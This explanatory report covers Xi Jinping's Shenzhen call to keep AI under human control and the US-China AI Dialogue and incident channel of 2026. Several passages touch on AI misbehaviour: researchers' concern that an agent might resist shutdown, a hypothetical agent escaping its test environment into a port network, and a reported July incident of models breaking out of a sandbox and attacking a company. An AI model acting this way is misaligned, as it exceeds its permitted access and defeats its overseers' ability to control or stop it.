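# Xi Jinping's appeal to keep AI under human control, Shenzhen, November 2026

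## The Shenzhen meeting, the two governments and the terms they use

On the afternoon of 19 November 2026, Chinese President Xi Jinping met US President Donald Trump in Shenzhen, where Xi was hosting the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Beijing published an account of the talks the same day. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), one English version from the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, gives Xi's remarks, which end with a single sentence on artificial intelligence (AI). Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, prevent the security risks of AI, and "ensure that AI is always under human control".

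Xi was addressing a rival, since American and Chinese companies build most of the world's leading AI systems and Washington uses export controls to limit the sale of advanced AI chips to China. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened those limits, including for chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026).

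### Four summits in one year

Trump and Xi had already met twice in 2026. During Trump's state visit to Beijing in May, they held talks at the Great Hall of the People on 14 May and met privately the next day at Zhongnanhai, the walled compound from which China's leaders govern. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds a Private Meeting* (2026), Xi announced that they had agreed on a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Chinese officials have since used that phrase as the framework for the whole relationship, including the Shenzhen remarks on AI.

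Xi made the return visit in late September and held three days of talks in Washington. He urged AI safeguards at the White House on 24 September, and The Business Times quoted him in the headline of *‘Under human control’* (2026), so he had used the phrase about two months before Shenzhen. On 26 September the two governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The September agreements also set up government talks on AI, the AI Dialogue, which Washington calls the SI Dialogue.

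The third meeting, in Shenzhen, lasted about an hour. Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). AI was one of several subjects that day. Soon after their talks, the two presidents met Russia's Vladimir Putin to discuss nuclear arms and energy.

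A fourth meeting is due in Miami, at the summit of the Group of 20 large economies (G20) on 14 and 15 December. Trump said in early December that Xi would come, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026) ("Xi Jinping will take part in the G20 in Florida"). Trade will probably take up much of the agenda, because the two countries' tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027.

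Trump was in Shenzhen for APEC, a forum founded in 1989 in which 21 Pacific Rim members discuss trade and growth. Its leaders' statements are not binding. It calls its members "economies" because Taiwan and Hong Kong belong to it alongside China. Taiwan's representative in Shenzhen was Stan Shih, the founder of the computer maker Acer. Members take turns hosting. South Korea hosted in 2025 and China in 2026, so Xi chaired the leaders' meeting on 18 and 19 November as well as holding talks with Trump. Ng writes that Beijing used its role as host to promote regional integration and free trade against what it describes as rising protectionism.

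### How each government reports a meeting

Most of what the public knows about a closed meeting between leaders comes from readouts. A readout is one government's summary, which the other government has not agreed to. When a Chinese readout includes the words "the two sides agreed", that is China's report of an agreement. The three-way meeting with Putin the same afternoon produced a four-point joint statement in the name of all three countries. Xi's sentence on AI does not have the standing of a joint statement.

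The Beijing talks in May give some idea of how closely the Chinese drafters follow what Xi says. At the filmed opening, Xi asked whether the two countries could escape the "Thucydides Trap", the danger of war between a rising power and an established one. Senate Democrats' *President Trump Holds a Bilat with Xi Jinping of China in Beijing* (2026) records the interpreter's English. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) gives the same passage almost word for word, without the pleasantries.

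The Chinese readout also omits some of what was said in public. Ng reports that Xi told Trump in front of the press in Shenzhen that "the efforts you have made are there for all to see". The readout leaves out this compliment and Trump's public remarks about Iran and the Strait of Hormuz, but includes his statement that the United States does not support "Taiwan Independence". It also doesn't mark where Xi's public opening remarks end. Outside readers have no recording of what was said after the press left the room, and the account of Trump's side of the conversation needs more caution than the account of Xi's, because Chinese officials are summarising another country's president.

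Chinese positions reach the public in four main forms.

The Foreign Ministry readout is the fullest. It often switches to the first person mid-paragraph ("I look forward to working with President Trump") and ends with the names of the senior officials present.

Xinhua, the state news agency, publishes the same material as news. Its Chinese report of the Shenzhen talks, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") (Yang and Wang, 2026), is time-stamped 16:13 and matches the embassy's English text almost sentence for sentence. China's version was therefore public before Xi and Trump began their next appointment, the meeting with Putin, which started at 16:16 according to Nikkei Asia's live blog, *APEC live* (2026).

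Xinhua's English service then published a shorter report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). It refers to the "safety risks" of AI instead of "security risks", puts the AI sentence before the one on Taiwan, and omits Trump's mention of AI. The Chinese text uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so any argument based on the choice between the two English words depends on a translator's decision.

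Chinese embassy websites repost ministry texts for foreign readers, and the embassy in Sierra Leone lists them under "China News". Its *President Xi Jinping Welcomes U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) and Xinhua's *Xi welcomes Trump at Shenzhen airport* (2026) give the same remarks from both men for Trump's arrival on 18 November. The embassy's text puts some of them in the first person, while Xinhua's uses reported speech.

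Lastly, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson takes questions at regular press conferences, and the ministry publishes the questions and answers. These can show how officials want a phrase understood, or what they decline to elaborate on, but the spokesperson answers only what reporters ask and often repeats the leader's wording.

How much weight each form carries is a matter of judgement, but the best guide is whose words it contains. Xi leads both the state and the ruling Communist Party, so a sentence attributed to him outranks anything a spokesperson adds. The Chinese text is safer to rely on than any translation. An embassy's repost widens the audience but adds no authority, and neither does repetition. China's military news site carried Xinhua's shorter English report at 18:49 on 19 November, and the website of the State Council, China's cabinet, had it at 18:51. Both sites carried the same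 text, so they are not separate confirmations of what Xi said.

Washington is less consistent than Beijing about issuing formal readouts. Both governments issued readouts after the first day of the May summit in Beijing. On the second day, a speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Making Sense of the Trump-Xi Summit* relied mainly on interviews with cabinet members and on Trump's own comments, and knew of no readout from either side, although the Chinese ministry's account of that day is time-stamped 16:42 Beijing time. After the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly described the talks on the business channel CNBC. A television remark is better evidence than a readout in one respect, because the speaker can be heard making it, but it has been checked far less and a colleague can contradict it the next day.

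### Why Washington says "super intelligence"

In the Chinese account of the meeting, Xi talks about AI and Trump talks about "super intelligence", but they mean the same technology. The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, for all AI. AI developers use *superintelligence*, usually written as one word, for a hypothetical system that outperforms the best human minds in almost every field.

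Trump announced the change on 22 September, as Walker (2026) reported in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, two days before he received Xi at the White House. He signed the executive order on 29 September, the date of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order requires federal departments and agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but does not change the wording of statutes. Trump has justified the change by saying, "It's not artificial, it's super." The order's stated reason is that today's systems far exceed what people had in mind when they coined the older term.

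*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's definition of Super Intelligence. The term means what "artificial intelligence" already means in federal law, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans have set. This definition is broad enough to include a program that recommends films. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. That period ended on 28 November.

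Officials follow the order unevenly. On 13 November, while every flight in the country was grounded, a reporter asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin whether AI might be involved, and Mullin replied, "We call it 'SI' around here, remember." Hendrix (2026) recounts the exchange in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* and thinks Mullin may have been half joking. In early December, Giella still found both terms on federal websites, sometimes on the same page. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

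The White House said after the September summit that Xi and Trump had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News. China's own texts from November do not show Xi using it. The Chinese report by Yang and Wang uses *rengong zhineng*, the ordinary Chinese for artificial intelligence, in Xi's remarks and *chaoji zhineng*, super intelligence, in Trump's. Beijing seems willing to quote the American term without adopting it.

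The difference in vocabulary can mislead readers. When the Chinese readout has Trump calling for more cooperation in "farm products, energy, super intelligence and other fields", "super intelligence" means AI, and he is not proposing to build a machine smarter than people. Xi's call for human control applies to today's AI as well as any future superhuman system, because the word he used covers the AI that already exists.

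### What "human control" can mean

Neither Xi's sentence nor its English translations specify what humans must be able to do for AI to count as under their control. Suppose a power company gives the job of balancing an electricity grid to an AI agent, a program that acts on its own to pursue a goal. The agent can start generators, open circuit breakers and cut off supply to a district.

The company could require an engineer's approval before the agent cuts off a district. Engineers and military planners often call this having a human "in the loop". It is the strictest and slowest arrangement, and it weakens as the number of requests grows, because an engineer who has to approve one every few seconds will soon approve them without reading them.

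The company could instead settle for supervision, with a human "on the loop". The agent acts without asking, while the engineer watches a screen and can block or reverse its actions. This works if the engineer understands what is on the screen and has time to react. Some faults spread through a grid in seconds, so the engineer may not see a bad decision until the power has gone out.

In the weakest version, the engineer can shut the agent off but cannot control its individual decisions. Shutdown does not undo what the agent has already done, and somebody must then run the grid by hand. If the company has let its human operators go, nobody will dare to shut the agent off, even though the switch still works. Many AI safety researchers also worry that a sufficiently capable agent might act to prevent its own shutdown.

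A government could describe any of these arrangements as human control, but they differ greatly in how much they would restrict. Requiring approval for every action would rule out much of what companies now sell AI agents to do, while requiring an off switch would rule out very little. Two governments could both endorse "human control" and still expect different things of their power companies or armies.

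State control is separate from human control. It concerns who may build or use AI, and with which chips, licences or permits. A state could license a single company to run the grid agent without checking whether an engineer is supervising it, while engineers in a country with no licensing might still approve every switch. The two are easy to confuse because "human control" does not specify which human, who might be the engineer at the screen, the company's management or a ministry. American export controls are a clear example of state control. They affect which Chinese firms can get advanced chips, but they do not give anyone the ability to shut down the systems those firms build.

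## The agreements on AI reached in Beijing and Washington, May to September 2026

When Xi asked Trump in Shenzhen to keep AI "always under human control", he repeated a phrase he had used at a White House ceremony with Trump on 24 September. The Chinese account of their closed talks that day includes a close variant. By then the two governments had been discussing AI on and off since May.

### The May agreement and the Geneva talks before it

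On 19 May, four days after Trump left Beijing, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered a question about AI at the daily press briefing. Guo said the two presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on the subject and had agreed to talks between their governments. Guo also called China and the United States "two leading AI powers" that needed to work together on developing and governing the technology. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) gives the answer in two short paragraphs, which do not mention human control or include a date, agenda or list of participants for the talks.

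Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), an analysis published in Shanghai ten days after the summit, collects American officials' earlier remarks about the plan. On 14 May Bessent told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking". He said they would set up a "protocol" of best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", a term that covers criminal and terrorist groups. On the way home Trump said that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails".

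Bessent's protocol was aimed at third parties. The Fudan analysts argue that this moved the conversation away from military rivalry and towards a threat both governments could admit they shared. They also noted that Bessent said Washington was willing to talk because "we are in the lead". In an interview reported by Reuters, he said the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI and then "roll those out to the world". Guo had spoken of the two powers improving governance together, whereas Bessent envisaged the United States leading and others adopting its standards.

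The Fudan analysis attributes the Treasury Secretary's role in AI partly to David Sacks's departure in March as the White House's AI and crypto "czar". The two countries' trade and economic teams were also already in regular contact and had begun to discuss AI before the summit.

The Fudan analysts describe the May agreement as a resumption because American and Chinese officials had held talks on AI before. They met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, exactly two years before Trump and Xi met in the Great Hall of the People. The Geneva meeting was held to carry out an understanding that Xi and President Joe Biden had reached in San Francisco, and the officials discussed AI's risks and global governance. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The officials were supposed to meet again, but a second round never reached the agenda after Trump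 returned to office in early 2025.

### The New York talks of 20 September

AI came up again when the two economic teams met in New York, four days before Xi's visit to the White House. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer represented the United States. Afterwards Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. *Bessent*, an Associated Press report by Sedensky (2026), quotes him as saying that, as with any cross-border activity, it was important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the world's top two AI powers.

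The Chinese account is much less detailed. Xinhua's report, which China Daily published as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), ends with the sentence "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues." It contains nothing about a notification mechanism, although China Daily put AI in the headline.

On 21 September the mechanism was still only a US proposal. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Beijing had not said whether it accepted, and that the proposal left out chip export controls. Lawrence and Nitzberg (2026) reported in *Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement* that, according to unnamed sources who spoke to Fox Business, Trump would decide whether to approve the "hotline". George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, was therefore somewhat premature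 in describing the mechanism to the Associated Press as an "initial outcome" that other countries might copy.

Trump had resisted calls to slow AI development for much of September, arguing that a slowdown would help China catch up. A system for reporting incidents does not slow development, so he probably found it easier to accept than a limit on what companies may build.

### 24 September at the White House

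Hours before the meeting, Trump wrote on his social network, Truth Social, that super intelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added "That is China's position also" and "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. He did not explain the last remark, but he seems to have meant that prosecutors can deal with harmful uses of AI under existing law, so developers need no new rules. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) places the post among similar statements. Two days earlier Trump had told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States would encourage the technology and reject any global mechanism to control it. Earlier in the month he had called fears about AI a hoax.

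At the arrival ceremony inside the White House, Xi said the two countries had both the capability and the responsibility to "develop and manage AI for good", and to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control". The Business Times took this as a sign of some openness to setting boundaries, in contrast to Trump. The remark is the best evidence that the Shenzhen appeal was not new, because Xi made it in public and the quotation does not depend on a summary of a closed meeting.

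Xi's appeal is also hard to reconcile with Trump's claim that China wanted AI left where it was. Still, the two men's positions may be closer than this suggests, because Xi named no rule, limit on capability or pause. A government could accept his sentence without changing any law. Trump was rejecting restrictions that Xi had not specified, at least in public.

The two then talked in the Oval Office for about 90 minutes. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs gave AI a full paragraph in its readout, whereas AI would get only one sentence in November. Xi proposed that the two sides continue their dialogue, exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". The readout continues, "AI must be kept under human control." He also asked for a "people-centered approach", so that AI would serve human progress.

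Misuse and loss of control are separate dangers. If a saboteur orders an AI agent that balances a power grid to black out a city, the agent is being misused but is still under human control. If it cuts off the city against its operators' wishes, they have lost control of it, though nobody has misused it. Bessent's worry in May about criminals and terrorists was about misuse. The two governments already had some common ground on that, but none of the American remarks from May or September addresses Xi's point about control.

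The Chinese wording, reproduced in a Chinese-language report by the Russian news agency Sputnik (2026), is a little more precise about the first danger and vaguer about the second. Where the English has "misuse and abuse", the Chinese has *lanyong* and *eyong*, roughly indiscriminate use and malicious use. For "control" it has *guankong*, which combines the words for managing and controlling. Chinese officials also use the word for traffic restrictions and epidemic measures, so it fits a ministry regulating an industry at least as well as an engineer able to switch off a system.

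Xi attached a complaint to the appeal, saying the right thing was for the two countries "to draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". The readout does not mention chips, but American export controls are the obvious target, since Beijing has long criticised them. China's access to chips had been uncertain all year. The Fudan analysis cites a Reuters report from the time of the May summit that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. By late May Nvidia had not delivered any. The American government, which Xi was asking to work with China on safety, also regarded Chinese AI companies themselves as a security problem. Before the May summit, the White House science office had accused actors based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's model.

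Trump's side of the conversation is known only from the Chinese readout. In it he agrees that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should maintain dialogue and strengthen cooperation. Stan reported that the White House had published no readout of its own by Friday morning. Trump's reported remarks sound different from his post that morning about leaving AI alone, but they do not strictly contradict it, because he could favour talking about AI and still oppose regulating it.

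The readout may not give Trump's exact words. It reports him as saying "AI", *rengong zhineng* in the Chinese text, although he had written "Super Intelligence (SI)" that same day. In November, Chinese officials quoted him as saying "super intelligence". Either Trump used the older term in the Oval Office, or the drafters in September replaced his term with their own.

### Two texts of the September agreement

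The White House published a fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), at about 11.30 pm on Friday 25 September. China published its list of outcomes the next day. An English version, the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), lists AI seventh, between cooperation against narcotics and the arrival of two giant pandas at Zoo Atlanta.

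The two governments seem to have worked from common wording. Both texts base the relationship on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and both rule out tolls on international waterways in almost the same words. The passages on AI are nearly as similar. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), a story from South Korea's Yonhap news agency, quotes the American passage on AI in full.

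| | White House fact sheet | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
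| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| The term "super intelligence" | The leaders agreed to use it | No such item |

Washington uses "SI" as a new name for the same technology as "AI", so the difference in terms may matter least, though it looks like the largest. Trump did not sign the order defining Super Intelligence until 29 September, so for four days the United States had a channel for "SI incidents" but no official definition of SI. The Chinese list also does not mention the agreement about terminology that the White House reported, so if Xi did agree to the new term, his officials ignored it within a day.

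"Established" suggests talks that already exist, while "agree on the establishment" suggests talks still to be set up. Yet both governments refer to the "next" exchange, so both must count something as an earlier one, though neither identifies it. It could be the Geneva meeting of 2024, the discussion in New York on 20 September or the presidents' conversation. Xi's proposal to "continue" the dialogue has the same ambiguity.

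The Chinese text required the next exchange to take place in November, while the American text said "by November". An October meeting would have satisfied only the American text. "By November" can mean either before the month begins or no later than its end. Sputnik translated it into Chinese as "before November". Yonhap's reporter thought it referred to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, which would make the American and Chinese dates the same. The difference may only reflect a drafter's habit, and it mattered little once officials began preparing a November round.

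Neither China's seventh item nor the American sentences on the Dialogue and the channel mention human control or joint prevention of misuse, although Xi had proposed joint prevention two days earlier. An agreement to "exchange views" commits a government only to meeting and talking. When Xi raised human control again in November, he was asking for something the September agreement had left out.

Washington also moved quickly to limit what the talks could become. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He added that the United States would reject "a globalist scheme of control". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the post beside the fact sheet. The post rules out an international regulator more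 clearly than a two-country arrangement, and China could read it as either excluding or allowing the latter.

### What the two governments left undefined

Each government has publicly described the AI incident channel in only one sentence. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, mentions that some people had compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", but the agreement on that hotline was more detailed. When Washington and Moscow agreed on it in 1963, they attached an annex setting out the cable route and the teleprinters each side would supply.

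Much is missing from the agreements. Suppose, for example, that an AI agent built by an American company escapes its test environment and gets into a Chinese port's computer network, where it copies some files but damages nothing.

It is unclear whether this counts as an incident. Neither government defined the term, an omission that Stan and Berkowitz both pointed out in the American text. Bessent's proposal of 20 September covered only incidents that could affect national security, but neither September text includes that condition. The channel might now cover lesser events, or the negotiators might have failed to agree on a threshold. The two governments could disagree, for example, about whether an intrusion without damage counts.

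If it does count, someone has to notify the other government, and neither text names an office in either country to do so. Bessent and He Lifeng's teams had discussed the subject, but a finance ministry is not an obvious place to report a cyber intrusion at night. The Chinese list mentions a separate agreement between the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, so an army's AI system might fall under the military arrangement, the AI channel or both. The port's managers would not know whether they were dealing with a runaway program or an American intelligence operation, and that uncertainty is the best argument for having a channel.

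There is no time limit for the call, though an agent can move through a network in minutes. If the call waits for approval from senior officials, it may come after the port has shut down its systems or retaliated. The American government may also be slow to learn of the escape, since the agent belongs to a private company. A workable deadline would have to run from a defined event, whether the escape, the company's discovery of it or the company's report to Washington.

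Disclosure is probably the hardest part. To help the port, the Americans would need to explain what the agent can do and which software flaw it used to get in, and the same flaw might exist in American ports. The company would not want a competitor's government to learn how its model works, and Chinese officials could not easily check whether the explanation was complete. The American government would have good reasons to disclose little, and neither text requires fuller disclosure.

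The texts may not even oblige either government to contact the other. In New York, Bessent proposed a *notification* mechanism, which implies that each side would tell the other when something happened. The presidents agreed to a *communication* channel, which a government can maintain without ever using. The change of word could be accidental, but a week after the announcement, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described notification as something Washington intended to propose, which suggests that the negotiators had not settled it in September.

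ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press story, concluded that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs and that China's one-page statement gave few details. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, was more positive in the same report. To Wang, the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management looked like an attempt to make stability between the two countries outlast the presidents' friendship. For that to happen, officials would have to define what the presidents had left undefined, and the Dialogue's November round was their first scheduled chance to do so.

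## Chinese and American statements in the weeks before Shenzhen

Trump landed in Shenzhen less than eight weeks after the Washington agreements. In that time, Chinese officials spoke publicly about AI and the United States several times, more often about keeping the technology open than about keeping it under control. Bessent described the AI Dialogue in more detail than either government had before.

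### Guo Jiakun on the United Nations

On 28 September a reporter at the Foreign Ministry's daily briefing in Beijing asked Guo whether the US–China talks would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. Without answering yes or no, Guo said China wanted the United Nations to be "the main channel" for AI governance and was also willing to keep talking to Washington "through inter-governmental dialogue on AI and other channels". Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that he called such exchanges integral to the relationship of "strategic stability" announced in May.

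Guo was probably trying to reassure other governments, which had reason to worry that the two leading AI powers would settle the rules between themselves. Beijing meant the Dialogue to run alongside the UN's work. Trump and Kratsios had already made clear that Washington did not want the UN to have a role in setting the rules. So although the two governments had agreed to talk, they disagreed about where the talks might lead.

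Guo asked nothing specific of the United States. He offered only to continue a dialogue that China had agreed to two days before.

### Xie Feng's interview with Newsweek

Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, addressed the American public in an interview that Newsweek published on 30 September. ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026), a repost of a Washington Examiner article, quotes the interview at length. Xie asked the United States to treat AI as a "new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation" rather than draw an "iron curtain" around it, borrowing Winston Churchill's term for the division of Europe after the Second World War. He also warned against "technological decoupling, enclosure, and self-isolation", so he was probably referring to American export controls and resistance to Chinese AI models.

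Xie said the two countries needed to "jointly install guardrails and brakes" and avoid an arms race. Trump had also talked about guardrails on his way home from Beijing in May. The call for brakes went further than anything Xi had publicly asked for in September. Guardrails keep a system within limits, while brakes slow or stop it, and Xie did not say what he wanted to be able to stop. He may have meant an AI system that misbehaves, which would require something close to an off switch, the weakest form of human control. He may instead have meant slowing or stopping AI development, an idea Trump had spent much of September rejecting.

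To support his case for openness, Xie pointed to an incident in July. OpenAI models had escaped their sandbox, a closed testing environment, and attacked Hugging Face, an American AI start-up. Hugging Face stopped the attack using a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Xie concluded that "open source and openness do not create insecurity".

The July attack is a real example of people losing control of an AI system, and it is more serious than most diplomats' hypotheticals. But it supports a narrower conclusion than Xie's. Hugging Face benefited from having a capable model that it could run itself, but an attacker can download the same model. The developer can't recall the copies or switch them off, so open-weight models fit poorly with Xie's own call for brakes. American critics instead suspect China of flooding the market with free models to make users dependent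 on systems linked to Beijing.

Much of the rest of the interview repeated Xi. Xie's remark that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other" matches the Chinese readout of 24 September word for word. He also described the November round of the Dialogue as a way to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", a goal that Xi had proposed at the White House but that the September agreement had left out. In Sputnik's account, Xie says the round is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, the wording that both governments had accepted. He may well have said both. He confirmed the November round and the incident channel but added nothing to what the governments had already announced.

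Xie had probably used the curtain image before, in a speech to American business leaders on 17 June. The news portal Sina lists "iron curtain" among the keywords of the embassy's account of that speech, *谢锋：人工智能不能野蛮生长、跑马圈地* (2026) ("Xie Feng: AI must not grow wild or become a land grab"). *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit* (Tao and Yin, 2026) reported that China's premier, Li Qiang, opposed a "digital iron curtain" when he opened the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 3 November. Speaking to about 1,800 officials, executives and researchers from many countries, Li promised that China would respect other countries' legitimate cybersecurity concerns and promote technology transfer and knowledge sharing. He did not specify which technologies or partners the promise covered.

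### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the Dialogue on the evening of 10 November in New York, at the sixtieth-anniversary gala of the National Committee on US–China Relations, a non-profit that promotes engagement between the two countries. Some reports give the date as 11 November because it was already that day in Asia. The Treasury released his prepared text. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises it, and *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, quotes the main passages on AI.

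The Dialogue already existed on paper, and Bessent announced what he expected it to do. He said the United States had begun it at Trump's direction to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare how they check powerful models before launch and how they go about "keeping human judgment firmly in command". They would also have a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

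Testing before release was the most concrete item either government had yet put on the agenda. A developer might check whether a new model can break into computer networks or help someone build a weapon. By exchanging best practices, each government could learn how the other designs such tests and what it counts as a failure. Neither would have to hand over a model or share its results, so both would give up fairly little, but each would have to trust what the other said about its own models' abilities.

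The remark about human judgment matters more for Xi's appeal. American officials had not taken up Xi's point about control in May or September, but Bessent did so nine days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, in words close to Xi's own. One phrase in a dinner speech is too little evidence that Bessent wanted people to make the decisions, and not just have an off switch, though "judgment" might suggest it. He presented human judgment as a subject on which the two sides could compare methods, and he committed neither government to a rule.

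Chinese state media did not use the overlap. Xinhua's report of the dinner, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), mentions the Dialogue and its aims but leaves out human judgment, model testing and the alert channel. The article is short and covers several speakers, so the omission may mean little. It also leaves out Bessent's warning that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

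Bessent devoted much of his remarks on AI to warning that American and Chinese interests would not always coincide, and that the two countries would not approach every challenge in the same way. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that his plan contained no commitment to slow AI development. He and Trump both held that Washington would discuss how to test and supervise powerful models while American companies kept building them as fast as they could.

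Xie spoke at the same dinner. *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (Sedensky, 2026) quotes him on reciprocity and the gains from cooperation. Xie told the guests that China's national rejuvenation and "making America great again" could complement each other. The report is mostly about trade, which Sedensky expected to be high on the agenda in Shenzhen, and none of the remarks in it is about AI.

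### Mao Ning on "exclusive circles"

At the regular Foreign Ministry briefing on 16 November, spokesperson Mao Ning made China's last notable statement on AI before the summit week's speeches. A reporter asked whether an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries would affect the coming meeting between Xi and Trump. China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026) ("Foreign Ministry: the two sides are in communication about a presidential meeting") gives the question and her full answer.

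Mao called AI the common wealth of all humanity. She said nobody should draw ideological lines in the field or form "closed and exclusive small circles", and that all parties should work together to develop and govern the technology. She said only that the two sides were in communication about the meeting, without confirming that it would take place or linking it to the agreement.

The agreement was the San Francisco Declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for economic security in AI. Its members agreed to treat the protection of critical technology supply chains as a shared task, according to PTI's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Sputnik lists the other signatories as Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed to protect the goods, software, materials and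 know-how that go into AI, as well as ports, logistics networks, communications and energy supplies. Australia, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, all APEC members, had therefore joined Washington's group just before Xi hosted the APEC summit.

Mao was objecting to a specific American initiative, though she did not name the United States. This is easy to miss without the reporter's question. EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026), which follows a Turkish news agency's report, leaves the question out and presents her words as part of a general Chinese push for cooperation. She was almost certainly not reacting to the tighter chip restrictions that the United States announced on the same date, because it was still the middle of the night in Washington when she spoke.

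She asked the United States and its partners to stop organising AI supply chains around a group that excludes China, but offered nothing specific in return. The same objection applies, up to a point, to the AI Dialogue, which has only two members. Guo's answer in September had provided a defence, because he treated the UN as the main channel and the talks with Washington as one route among others. Beijing sees no such defence for a supply-chain group, because the group's purpose is to decide whom its members can rely on.

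### The November round and the incident channel on the eve of the summit

On 26 September Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round of the Dialogue would take place in November. China's Commerce Ministry had already identified the previous round on 24 September, when its spokesperson, He Yadong, said that China and the United States had held their "first dialogue" on AI during the trade consultations in New York, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). He Yadong spoke before Xi and Trump met at the White House that day, so he cannot have meant their conversation.

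The first round was therefore part of the trade talks that Bessent, Greer and He Lifeng led on 20 September. The Commerce Ministry formally placed it under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, which helps explain why it was Bessent, the treasury secretary, who described plans to test AI models. Neither side has said which officials discussed AI in New York, or whether any of them were technical specialists.

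Less evidence is available on the second round. In early November, Greer and He Lifeng spoke by video. Greer's office said he had pressed China on farm purchases, rare earths and other critical minerals, while Xinhua reported Chinese concern about American economic restrictions. In Sedensky's account, neither summary mentions AI. On 10 November, Bessent still described the Dialogue's exchanges as expected and named no participants, date or venue. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due.

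On that evidence, the promised round had not taken place by 17 November, though China's deadline was the end of the month. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the Dialogue, so the two governments may have intended to count the presidents' conversation as the November round, as Yonhap's reporter had assumed in September. An hour-long conversation that also had to cover trade and Taiwan would have left little time to compare test methods.

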